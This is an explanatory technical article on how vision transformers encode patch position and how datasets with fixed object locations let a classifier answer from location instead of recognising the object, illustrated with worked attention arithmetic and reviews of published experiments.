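# Positional shortcuts in vision transformers: when fixed object locations let a model ignore content

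## How a vision transformer is told where each patch is

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes the vectors using an operation called attention. Attention does not use the patches' locations in the image, so designers supply them separately, most often by adding another vector, called a positional embedding, to each patch's vector. If the training images always show a given kind of object in the same place, the network can learn a positional shortcut, which means it gets the right label from the location alone, without recognising the object.

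Suppose a program draws one white shape on a black background, always placing circles in the left half and squares in the right half. A vision transformer trained to name the shape gets 100% on both the training images and new images from the same program. It may have learned to respond to curved edges and corners, as its designer intended, or it may just as well answer "circle" whenever anything appears on the left. Both strategies score 100%, so nobody can tell from the score which one the network learned.

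### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out the standard design. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colours). A linear map, meaning one matrix of trained weights that all patches share, converts those numbers into a vector of whatever width the network uses, which in the base-sized model happens to be 768 again. The result is a token, the unit a transformer works on. Then comes the location. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, write the whole step as

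$$Y_i = \mathrm{Linear}(X_i) + P_i$$

where $X_i$ stands for the pixels of patch $i$, $P_i$ for the positional embedding of the $i$-th place in the grid, and $Y_i$ for the vector that enters the first transformer block. The first term depends on the pixels and not on $i$; the second depends on $i$ and not on the pixels. So a patch showing the top of a circle has the same first term on the left of the image as on the right, and only $P_i$ differs. After the addition just the sum remains, and later layers can draw on either ingredient.

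Attention works on these vectors as follows. Three trained matrices turn each token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, its own included. It scales the results and converts them into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function), then uses the weights to average the values:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

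Here $D_h$ is the length of a query. Queries and keys both derive from $Y$, which contains $P$, so the weights can depend on pixels, location, or both. Each block of the base-sized model runs twelve of these operations ("heads") in parallel, then applies a small network to each token separately. The model stacks twelve such blocks.

At the end, the network must turn 196 patch vectors into one prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It contains no pixels but picks up information from the patches through attention, and the classifier uses its final state. The alternative is average pooling, which classifies the mean of the final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that both work about equally well, once each has a suitable learning rate. Average pooling does not protect against a positional shortcut. Although the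 mean does not depend on the order of the vectors, the layers may already have encoded location in the vectors themselves, and the mean keeps that information.

### What attention does without position vectors

Without $P_i$, the network gives the same answer for a circle on the left and a circle on the right. Moving the circle 112 pixels to the right shifts it by exactly seven patches, so on a plain black background the new image consists of the same 196 patches in a different order. The patch that shows the top of the circle has the same query as before, and the layer compares that query with the same 196 keys. The weights come from a sum over all the keys, which does not depend on their order, so the output for this patch is unchanged. The same is true of every other patch, so each layer produces the same vectors as before in a new order. The average at the end and the class token are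 therefore identical for both images.

The general proof takes one line. Let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, which does nothing but reorder rows, and let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. Reordering the tokens replaces them with $\Pi Q$, $\Pi K$ and $\Pi V$, and

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi Q K^\top \Pi^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi V \;=\; \Pi\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi^\top \Pi V \;=\; \Pi\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) V$$

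The first step holds because softmax acts on each row separately, and reordering a row's entries reorders its outputs the same way. The second holds because $\Pi^\top\Pi$ is the identity. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, prove the same for a whole transformer block. Shuffling the input therefore shuffles the output the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Many papers call it "invariance" instead, but the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses "invariant" for the result for any single token and "equivariant" for the result for the whole set. For images, the consequence is that the patches are an unordered set, as Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*. For text, Cirrincione (2026) concludes in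 *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that a transformer without a positional signal cannot solve any task in which order matters.

A network can get some information about location even without $P_i$. The linear map preserves the layout of pixels inside a patch, so shifting an object by five pixels changes the patches. If the drawing program happens to place circles and squares at different offsets from the patch grid, the network can use that difference. A background that gets brighter from left to right would also provide information about location. Natural photographs contain many such hints. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) found that networks without positional embeddings still develop spatial structure, with nearby patches ending up with similar vectors, but that this structure collapses when the patches change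 places.

The model needs $P_i$ because any shape bigger than one patch is an arrangement of patches. A network that cannot distinguish arrangements has to tell a circle from a square by the bits of edge it contains, and it cannot tell a face from the same face cut into patches and randomly rearranged. Trainable position vectors remove this restriction. Yun and colleagues prove that a transformer with them can approximate any continuous function of its input on a bounded domain, to any accuracy. Such functions include ones that recognise a circle wherever it is, but also ones that respond to where an object is and ignore what it is.

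### Learned, sinusoidal and rotary embeddings

Designers commonly supply the location in one of three ways. The first two are absolute positional embeddings, which add $P_i$ once, at the input.

A learned position embedding is a table of trainable vectors, one for each patch position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the positions in reading order, so the second row of their grid starts at number 15. The vectors initially hold no information about the grid and are trained with the rest of the model. After training, neighbouring patches have similar vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. In the original comparison, several ways of encoding position performed almost equally well, but using none lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) still describes learned absolute embeddings as a strong and widely used baseline.

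A sinusoidal embedding is computed from a formula. For position $n$ in a sequence, it consists of pairs $\sin(\omega n), \cos(\omega n)$ at many frequencies $\omega$, from high frequencies that separate neighbouring positions to very low ones that separate distant positions. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for images that uses half of the entries for the column and half for the row.

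Rotary embedding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the patches, so the $P_i$ term drops out of the first equation. It acts inside attention, in every layer. Treat the numbers in a query or key as pairs, picture each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turn the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's place. If complex numbers stand for the arrows, the score between a query at place $n$ and a key at place $m$ becomes

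$$\mathrm{Re}\!\left[q_n\, k_m^{*}\, e^{\,i(n-m)\theta}\right]$$

where $\theta$ sets the speed of rotation and the star marks the complex conjugate. Only the difference $n-m$ is left. For images, the usual "axial" version turns some pairs according to the column and the others according to the row. That treats the two directions as independent, as van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025), in *A Circular Argument*, point out. Heo and colleagues let the network learn a mixture of both, so that one pair can respond to a diagonal offset.

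A scheme based on offsets can still reveal absolute location. A patch in the leftmost column has no patches to its left, which distinguishes it from a patch in the middle. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) predicted a patch's coordinates from the output of DINOv3, a widely used image model with rotary embeddings. Trained networks also depend on this positional information. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), editing only the internal features that encode position changed a classifier's predictions for the same image.

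### Two meanings of "fixed"

The word "fixed" causes a lot of confusion here because people use it for two unrelated facts.

The positional embedding $P_i$ is the same vector for every image. Position 1 gets $P_1$ whether the image shows a circle, a square or nothing. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, call this "image-independent". Something that is the same in every image cannot, by itself, carry any information about the label. This caused a problem for Bruintjes and van Gemert when they tried to measure how much the positional embedding contributes to a prediction. They started with Kernel SHAP, a method that scores a part of the input by replacing it with its average over a dataset and recording how the output changes. The average of $P_i$ over any dataset is $P_i$, so replacing it changes nothing. They instead shuffled the embeddings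 among the positions.

The other is a fact about the dataset: circles always appear on the left. This comes from the drawing program, not the network, and it makes location a position cue, something that helps predict the label.

A positional shortcut requires that location predict the label and that the network have access to location. Scattering the shapes at random removes the first condition. If the circles stay on the left but the positional embedding is removed, location still predicts the label perfectly, but the network has no access to it unless position leaks in some other way. When both conditions hold, the network can get the right answer from just $P_i$ and occupancy, meaning whether patch $i$ contains any object.

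Confusingly, papers also call sinusoidal embeddings "fixed", as Cirrincione and Mannes both do, meaning that training does not change them. "Untrained" would be clearer. A learned embedding also stays the same from one image to the next, so replacing one type with the other does not change how available the circles' location is to the network.

### Shortcut learning, and why test accuracy misses it

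The positional shortcut is one case of a wider phenomenon. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. A network with a shortcut gets new images right when they come from the same source as its training images, and fails only when they differ from those in some systematic way. This distinguishes it from a network that has only memorised its training images, which gets new images wrong even when they come from the same source.

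Their demonstration happens to be about location. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons always at the top left or bottom right. On new images with the same pattern it did very well. On images that broke the pattern it fell to random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that fit the training images equally well: the shape of the object, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the data favours the rule that the designer had in mind. (The third rule is a warning for the circles and squares too. If the squares have a larger area, a network that ignores location may be going by area rather than shape.)

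Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this because people usually split one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set. That is a good check against memorising, but any regularity in the pool ends up in both sets. Every circle in the pool is on the left, so every circle in the test set is too. The location rule and the shape rule then agree on every test image, and no score computed from those images can distinguish them. Making either set bigger with images from the same program doesn't help. Distinguishing the rules requires an image on which they disagree, such as a circle on the right.

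Whether relying on location counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the designer wanted. Bruintjes and van Gemert discuss SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The task is to name the middle digit and disregard its neighbours, so a network that ignored location would fail.

The star-and-moon network was a fully connected network, not a transformer. It had separate weights for every pixel, so location was built into it from the start. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image, but they can also learn position through effects at the image border and careless subsampling, as Bruintjes and van Gemert note. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. A vision transformer shares one linear map among all its patches, much as a convolutional network shares its filters, and then $P_i$ restores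 the location information.

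## How fixed object locations let position stand in for content

The positional embedding is the same in every image, so it cannot reveal the label by itself. The network must first detect that a patch contains an object, then combine that information with the patch's position vector to produce a signal that differs from image to image.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found much the same pattern inside a trained network. It identified 20 internal features that encode position and swapped their values between patches. Accuracy fell by 25 to 32 percentage points when a patch received values from a different patch, but by at most 0.7 points when the values came from the same patch in another image. The classifier therefore depends heavily on these features, but their values for any given patch are nearly interchangeable across images.

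### Four patches and one object

In a simple synthetic dataset, each image is a row of four patches, numbered from left to right. Half the images have a circle in patch 1 and the label 0, and the other half have a square in patch 4 and the label 1. The remaining three patches in each image are black.

The label has two equally likely values, so it carries one bit of information. Shape and location each supply that bit. Location determines shape, so the two together still supply only one. A network that already gets the label from location therefore gains nothing by also learning shape.

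Every image has an object in some patch, and the four position vectors are the same for every image, so neither fact provides any information on its own. Knowing that patch 4 contains an object provides the whole bit, but a network has to combine occupancy with position to compute it.

Not every network can combine them. Consider the simplest possible model, which adds the position vectors to the patches, averages the four tokens, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. Write $c$, $s$ and $e$ for the vectors that the linear map produces from a circle, a square and an empty patch. The averages for the two kinds of image are

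$$\frac{c+3e}{4}+\frac{P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s+3e}{4}+\frac{P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4}{4}$$

Every image contains all four position vectors once, so their sum never changes. The two averages differ by $(s-c)/4$, which depends only on shape. Moving the circle to patch 4 doesn't change the average, so the model still predicts "circle". The model cannot use location as a shortcut, even though it has position vectors and location perfectly predicts the label in its training data.

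One attention step is enough to change that. Suppose the class token's query gives a score of 5 to an occupied patch and 0 to an empty one. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the occupied patch gets the weight

$$a = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 3} \approx 0.980$$

and each empty patch gets $b \approx 0.0066$. Suppose also that the value matrix keeps the position part of each token and drops the pixel part. For the circle image, the output is then

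$$0.980\,P_1 + 0.0066\,(P_2+P_3+P_4)$$

which is nearly $P_1$. For the square image it is nearly $P_4$. A linear classifier that separates $P_1$ from $P_4$ gets every label right, and shape has played no part in the calculation. Put the circle in patch 4 and the output is nearly $P_4$, so the answer is "square". A triangle in patch 1 comes out as "circle", and so does any smudge bright enough to earn the score of 5.

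Rearranging the sum shows why attention succeeds where averaging failed. For an object in patch $k$, the output is

$$b\,(P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4) + (a-b)\,P_k$$

The first term is the same for all images. The second depends on where the object is and vanishes only if $a = b$, which is plain averaging, so the attention doesn't need to be sharp. In a full grid of 196 patches, a score of 5 on a single occupied patch gives it a weight of only 0.43, because the 195 empty patches share the rest. Getting back to 0.98 would take a score of about 9.2. But the empty patches contribute almost the same amount in every image, so $P_k$ still stands out clearly.

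Attention is not the only operation that can do this. A single unit of the small per-token network in each transformer block is enough. Let $o_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ contains an object and 0 otherwise, and let $r_i$ be 1 for patch 4 and 0 for the others. The unit

$$\max(0,\; o_i + r_i - 1)$$

gives 1 for an occupied patch 4 and 0 in every other case. Averaged over the patches, that makes 0 for the circle image and 1/4 for the square image. What the simplest model lacked was a nonlinear step between adding the position vectors and averaging, and every standard vision transformer has dozens of those.

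This arithmetic proves that the solution exists and is small, but not that training finds it. A value matrix that also keeps the pixel part would pass on both shape and position, and the classifier could then use either.

### Detecting an object without recognising it

A network with a positional shortcut ignores the object's identity, but it still needs image content to find the object, so the common description that it "ignores the content" isn't strictly correct. In the example, the score of 5 requires a key that is similar for circles and squares but different for black patches, and total brightness is enough to produce one. Detecting whether a patch contains an object takes only a sum of its brightness and a threshold, whereas telling a circle from a square requires detecting some arrangement of edges or corners.

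Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, separated occupancy from identity by putting the same picture at either the top left of an image (class 1) or the bottom right (class 2), so only location distinguished the classes. A convolutional network with a single layer and one 5-by-5 filter classified the images perfectly. In a larger version, they put each of 3,000 photographs in both corners. Several standard networks learned this task too, and ResNet-18 still succeeded with a black border 128 pixels wide around the image. The same task should be, if anything, easier for a vision transformer, which gets location from $P_i$ at every patch and does not depend on border effects.

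Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) observed the first half of the mechanism in small transformers. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, they trained the models to match captions to one-dimensional "images" ten pixels long, in which each object is a single pixel whose number identifies the kind of object. In a one-layer version, the class token consistently attended to the occupied pixels. One of the four attention heads attended mostly to the object on the right, and still did when objects 17 and 19 changed places, so its attention depended much more on occupancy and position than on identity. This network also had to pass on what the objects were, because it had to name both in the caption, whereas in the four-patch shortcut the same kind of attention passes on only where the object is.

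A positional shortcut to the label therefore requires the set of occupied patches to vary between images in a way that correlates with the label. If every image fills the same patches, detecting occupancy doesn't help the network predict the label, even if each object's location is fixed. "The objects have fixed locations" covers both layouts that allow the shortcut and layouts that don't, so it is a poor description of a dataset.

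### Four ways to fix a location

| Layout | What the occupied patches reveal about the label | What the network may learn instead of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| The class determines the location | Everything | To answer from location alone |
| Every object goes in one place, whatever its class | Nothing | To recognise objects only in that place |
| Fixed slots with fixed roles | Nothing | To tie each role to its slot |
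| A few combinations of object and slot | Nothing, if every object is equally common in every slot | A separate detector for each combination |

**The class determines the location.** The four-patch example and the circles and squares in the two halves of an image are both coupled datasets, meaning that location and content always vary together. Such a dataset is also called a "diagonal dataset" because, in a table with shapes as rows and places as columns, only the diagonal cells contain images. Of the four layouts, this is the only one where position can fully replace content.

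Position can also stand in for the relation between objects. Kayhan and van Gemert used the order of two coloured blocks as the label, red left of green or green left of red, and put one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. A small convolutional network scored 100% on new images with that layout and 0.2% when the two classes swapped positions. Guessing would have given 50%, so a score near zero means the network followed location almost every time.

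Coupling can also be partial. If the program puts 90% of the circles on the left and 90% of the squares on the right, location supplies about 0.53 bits instead of 1. A network that uses only location is right 90% of the time and must learn something about shape to do better. Coupling can vary between classes in the same dataset, too. Bruintjes and van Gemert shrank the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and tied some classes to a single corner while scattering the others over all four. By their measure, the positional embedding contributed more to predictions for the tied classes.

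Checking one coordinate at a time can miss a link between position and class. In the star-and-moon images of Geirhos and colleagues, each class had two diagonally opposite corners. If both corners are equally common, half of the stars and half of the moons are on the left, so the column alone gives no information about the class. Neither does the row alone, but the two together determine the class. This layout is no harder for a vision transformer than one with stars on the left and moons on the right, because the attention output is a constant plus a multiple of $P_k$. If the position vectors are linearly independent, as 196 vectors of 768 numbers can be, a linear classifier can assign any label to any position.

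**Every object goes in one place.** Suppose the program now draws both the circle and the square in patch 1. Location is the same for both, so the network has to use content. But circles never appear in any other patch during training, so the network receives the sum $c + P_1$ and never $c + P_4$, and it can treat the sum as a single pattern. If $o_i$ in the unit above stands for "patch $i$ shows a circle", and $r_i$ is 1 for patch 1, the unit detects circles only in patch 1. On the training images, it does exactly as well as a detector that works in every patch.

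Biscione and Bowers (2021) report something similar in convolutional networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*. They placed every object, whatever its class, at the middle of the left edge of a black canvas and trained seven networks until each was at least 95% correct. They then tested the networks on the same objects in places where none had appeared in training. Most networks that had started from random weights recognised the objects only at or near the original location, and AlexNet and VGG16 fell to chance. DenseNet-121 was the exception and did well on most of the datasets. On handwritten letters, VGG16 got about 5%, against 3.8% for guessing. It got 84% when it had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with random cropping that showed it objects in many places.

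These networks distinguished ten classes whose objects all appeared in the same place, so they must have used the content, though they had learned to do so only in that place. Calling this a positional shortcut would be a mistake. A low score on a relocation test doesn't distinguish the two, because a network that classifies by location also fails that test. The type of error is a better clue. A network using a positional shortcut would predict the label associated with the object's new location, but in this layout no location is associated with a particular label.

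Photographs have a mild form of this layout because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, a tendency Bruintjes and van Gemert call capture bias. A network can use an object's central position to choose which of several objects to name, but not to identify it.

When objects have fixed locations and roles, position can be part of the task. Suppose the program always puts a reference object in patch 1 and a second object in patch 4, and the label is 1 if the second is larger. Every image fills the same two patches, so knowing which patches are occupied doesn't help predict the label. But the network still needs position, because swapping the two objects reverses the correct answer, and a network without position vectors would give the same answer either way. A network also needs position to name the middle digit of a house number.

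With this layout, the network may tie the role of reference object to a fixed position, because nothing in training distinguishes "compare with the reference object" from "compare with whatever is in patch 1". That may be fine for the designer's purposes, but it is a problem if someone takes the network's success as evidence that it has learned a general concept of a reference object.

To break the link between shape and location, a designer might show circles and squares equally often in patch 1 and patch 4. Location then gives no information about the shape, so a network with a perfect score must have learned to distinguish the shapes. But it may have learned to do so separately in each patch, using a per-position lookup. With two shapes and two patches, this lookup needs only four entries, none of which covers a circle in patch 2.

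Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG16 on 18 letters, two in each area. Afterwards, the network recognised letters only in their own areas. If the letters are equally common, identifying one of 18 takes about 4.2 bits of information. The area supplies 3.2 bits, so the content has to supply only one, enough to choose between two letters. The network may have used location to narrow the choice to two letters (lookup), or it may have built 18 detectors that each work in one area (coupling). Either would explain why it failed to recognise letters outside their own areas.

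Another pair of their experiments suggests that the link between letters and locations caused some of the failure to recognise letters in new places. When they left the upper right quarter of the canvas empty during training, the network partly recognised letters there afterwards. When they reserved that quarter for the letters T to Z and showed A to S everywhere else, it recognised A to S only where it had seen them. Only in the second experiment did the quarter predict T to Z, and a network that had learned this could use the location to rule out an A. The experiments also differ in how many letters appear in each region, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that link.

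Transformers seem less likely to rely on lookup when they are trained on more kinds of object. Yamamoto and colleagues gave their transformers five images of each object at random positions on the ten-pixel strip, then tested the object at positions where they had not shown it. Accuracy rose with the number of object categories, plausibly because storing a separate entry for every object and place takes much more capacity as objects are added, while a shared detector does not. Adding more arrangements of two objects made little difference. But their program always chose positions at random, and they never compared this with fixed positions, so the result doesn't show that varied placement is unimportant.

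### Where Lepori and colleagues put their objects

Published datasets rarely fit one of the four layouts exactly, so the details are worth checking. For example, *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same. Its images show objects on a white background of 224 by 224 pixels, drawn from 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colours. The training, validation and test sets each contain 6,400 images, half "same" and half "different".

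In the simpler task, called discrimination, an image contains two objects, and the label is "same" if they match in both shape and colour. The program places the objects at random without overlap, whatever the label, so their locations don't help predict it. Seeing only one object doesn't help either, because the label depends on how the two compare.

The program places each object at random, but always inside one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or inside exactly four of the smaller patches that some of the models use. Lepori and colleagues wanted this alignment because their methods for inspecting networks work best when a known set of tokens contains the whole object. The program also shifts each object by a few random pixels within its patches, so that its offset from the grid provides no clue. It samples new pixel colours for every object, with some noise, so that the network can't find a match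 by comparing individual pixels.

A network could still score well on this test by learning the shapes separately in each place. With 32-pixel patches there are 49 places, and two objects in each of 6,400 images make 12,800 objects, so each shape appears about 16 times in each place if the program uses all the places evenly. That is plenty for learning the shapes this way, and the test images use the same 49 places. Random placement rules out answering from location alone, but it doesn't establish that the network recognises a triangle the same way in every place.

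An earlier study from the same group, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), also put pairs of objects in random places, but without aligning them to patches. It tested the networks only on objects that were absent from training, so they could not succeed by looking up familiar objects. A vision transformer first trained to match photographs with captions (a method known as CLIP) and then on pairs of random squiggles scored 99.6% on new squiggles and 96.7% on pairs of photographed objects.

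In the harder task of Lepori and colleagues, relational match-to-sample, each image has four objects in two pairs. The network has to determine whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two results. The label is "same" if both pairs match or neither does, and "different" if only one does. The display pair is always in the top left corner, while the sample pair can be anywhere else.

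A model can therefore identify each pair's role from its position. The two objects in the top left corner are the display pair, and the other two are the sample pair. Position doesn't help the model predict the label, because the display pair is in the same corner for both labels and the program scatters the sample pair without regard to the label. This is the layout with fixed slots and fixed roles, except that only the display pair has a fixed slot.

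The results fit this analysis. A vision transformer trained from random weights got 50.1% on the test images and 49.2% on the training images, no better than guessing. If location had predicted the label, the network would probably have learned that rule, which is far easier than the intended one. CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained extensively on photographs, got about 98%.

The fixed corner shows which two objects to compare with each other. It also identifies the display pair, but this doesn't help with the answer, because exchanging the two pairs leaves the label unchanged. A network could usually answer correctly even without knowing how the objects are paired, by counting the matches among all four and answering "different" if the number is odd. This rule fails only when two pairs of different objects have one object in common. If the program draws such pairs independently from the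 256 objects, they share an object about 1.6% of the time.

CLIP does seem to group the objects. In its middle layers, attention between the two objects of a pair peaks before attention between the pairs, as one would expect if the network evaluates each pair and then compares the results. Lepori and colleagues could also reverse its final answer by editing the result for one pair at the fifth layer. How CLIP finds the pairs is less clear. It may use the corner or some other sign that two objects belong together, and we can't tell which from images in which the display pair never moves.

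## How attention uses position and content

Attention uses each token to compute both the attention weights and the values it averages, so the position vector in the token can affect the prediction through either the weights or the values. In the first layer, simple algebra separates the contributions of content and position.

### Four terms in the attention score

Write $E_i$ for the content part of token $i$, the output of the linear map, so that the token is $E_i + P_i$. Multiplying the query matrix by the key matrix gives a single matrix $W$, and the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is

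$$(E_i+P_i)^\top W (E_j+P_j) = \underbrace{E_i^\top W E_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{E_i^\top W P_j}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{P_i^\top W E_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{P_i^\top W P_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

Ke, He and Liu (2020) wrote out this expansion for text in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, and Yamamoto and colleagues use it for images.

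If the content–content term dominates, patches attend to each other because of what they show. A patch with a curved edge might attend to other curved edges, wherever they are. If the content–position term dominates, what a patch shows determines which places it attends to, so a patch with a curved edge might always attend to the top row. If the position–content term dominates, a patch's position determines what content it attends to, so a patch in the top row might attend to anything bright, while a patch in the bottom row attends to anything dark.

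The position–position term does not depend on the image's content. If it dominates, the attention weights are the same for every image. For example, each patch might attend to its left neighbour regardless of what either patch shows. *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) showed that heads like this can imitate a convolutional network. Nine heads, each fixed on a different offset, can reproduce a 3-by-3 filter.

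One term can dominate because softmax exponentiates the sum of the terms, so adding to a patch's score multiplies its weight before normalization. Suppose the position–position term gives patch 4 a score of 10 and every other patch 0, while content adds at most 2. Since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, patch 4 gets more than 99% of the weight in a row of four patches, whatever the others contain. Only differences between the patches' scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

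d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, ran into this problem when they started a transformer with strongly positional, convolution-like attention. It learned faster at first but ended up worse, because the attention "lazily ignores the content information". They fixed this by computing two separate sets of weights, one from content and one from position, and mixing them with a trainable gate in each head. After training on ImageNet, some heads in the first five layers still relied heavily on position, but in layers 6 to 10 the gates had practically shut it out. The gates don't measure everything, though. The model also kept its absolute positional embeddings, so the "content" scores could still contain some position.

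In the language model BERT, Ke and colleagues found that the two mixed terms were nearly uniform, so they contributed little to the choice of where to attend. They removed both terms, gave position its own query and key matrices, and stopped treating BERT's class token like a word at an ordinary position. Together, these changes raised the average score on a set of language tasks from 83.0 to 84.5. They argue that the mixed terms were nearly uniform because a word can appear almost anywhere in BERT's training text, so words and absolute positions are only weakly correlated. In a coupled dataset, content and position are strongly correlated, so we can't assume the mixed terms would also be nearly uniform in a network trained on one.

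For the class token, the four terms reduce to two. It contains no pixels, so its content vector, its position vector and therefore its query $q$ are the same for every image in the first layer. With $W_K$ for the key matrix, its score for patch $j$ is

$$q^\top W_K E_j + q^\top W_K P_j$$

The first part depends on what the patch shows, and the second only on where it is.

The expansion is exact only in the first layer of a simplified network. Standard vision transformers rescale each token before attention (layer normalisation) by a factor that depends on $E_i + P_i$ as a whole. In later layers, each token also contains information from other patches, so it no longer separates cleanly into the patch's content and its position.

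### Position and content in the values

The value path splits in two as well. With $W_V$ for the value matrix,

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V E_j + \sum_j a_{ij} W_V P_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ can depend on content or position, and the values can carry either, which gives four pure cases:

| | Values carry content | Values carry position |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights depend on content** | What the selected patches show, wherever they are | Where patches with a certain content are |
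| **Weights depend on position** | What certain places show | The same output for every image |

In the four-patch shortcut, with circles in patch 1 and squares in patch 4, the class token attended to the occupied patch based on its content and passed on that patch's position vector. The attention scores contained no position information, so a model can use a positional shortcut even when content dominates its scores.

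The opposite combination can produce the same shortcut. Suppose the class token gives patch 4 a weight of 0.980 in every image and the other patches 0.0066 each, and the values carry only content. With $c$, $s$ and $e$ for the content of a circle, a square and an empty patch, the outputs before the value matrix are

$$0.993\,e + 0.0066\,c \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.980\,s + 0.020\,e$$

for the circle image and the square image. The classifier has to distinguish a square from an empty patch, and brightness is enough for that. Put a circle in patch 4 and the answer is "square".

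A classifier with the same attention weights could also solve the task by detecting corners in the content from patch 4. It would recognise squares by their shape, but only in that patch, and would label a square in patch 1 "circle" because patch 4 is empty. The two networks would have identical attention maps, so a map with high attention from the class token to patch 4 can't show whether the network recognises the object's shape or only detects that an object is there.

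Whether a network has a positional shortcut depends on the weights, the values and the classifier together, so none of the four terms is a shortcut by itself.

Absolute embeddings can make it harder for a transformer to apply what it learns at one position to others, but they do not always do so. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) argues that a model has to learn similar patterns separately at every position because each position has its own vector. *Translution* (2025) argues that a transformer may struggle to recognise an object that has moved, since its absolute position has become part of the features. But the content part $W_V E_j$ is the same for a circle in any patch, so a network that relies on it can recognise circles everywhere. In one experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues with 4 by 4 pixel images, a one-layer transformer with learned absolute embeddings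 recognised single objects with 100% accuracy at positions where it had not seen those objects in training.

### Attention that depends on position alone

Jelassi and colleagues developed an early theory of how a vision transformer learns which places belong together. They simplified attention so that position alone determines the weights and the patches alone determine the values:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V X_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(P_i^\top W P_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(P_i^\top W P_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

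Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. They call this positional attention. It keeps only the position–position term, so the weights are the same for every image. The output still depends on the image because the weights only set how much each patch contributes, while the values carry the patch's content. A convolutional filter likewise uses the same offsets for every image, and its output still depends on the content at those offsets.

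The synthetic dataset divides the patches into equal-sized groups that are the same for every image. Each image has a label, +1 or −1, and a randomly chosen group that carries the signal. Every patch in that group contains a certain feature multiplied by the label. Patches in the other groups usually contain only noise, but occasionally contain the same feature with a random sign.

Suppose there are 36 patches in nine groups of four, and the label is +1. The signal group contributes four +1s. If the other groups contain three +1s and eight −1s, the total is −1, and a network that adds up the patches gets the wrong answer. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model that applies a function to one weighted sum of the patches is wrong at least one time in eight. A better rule is to find a group whose patches all have the same sign, which requires knowing which patches belong to each group.

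This dataset doesn't allow a positional shortcut, because any group can carry the signal for either label. Position matters only because it shows which patches to compare.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the groups. After training, each patch has its highest attention scores with the patches of its own group, which they call patch association, and the network classifies new images almost perfectly. They also prove that a transformer can solve the task just as well with position vectors that reveal nothing about the groups, so the task doesn't require patch association, and the preference for it comes from training.

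The proof follows the network through training. The value vector first grows in the direction of the feature, which lets the network detect it. At that point the network only adds up patches, and the random patches outweigh the signal. The error can fall further only if the attention scores change, and the scores within a group grow faster than the scores between groups. Once patches attend mainly to their own group, the value vector can grow again until the error is nearly zero.

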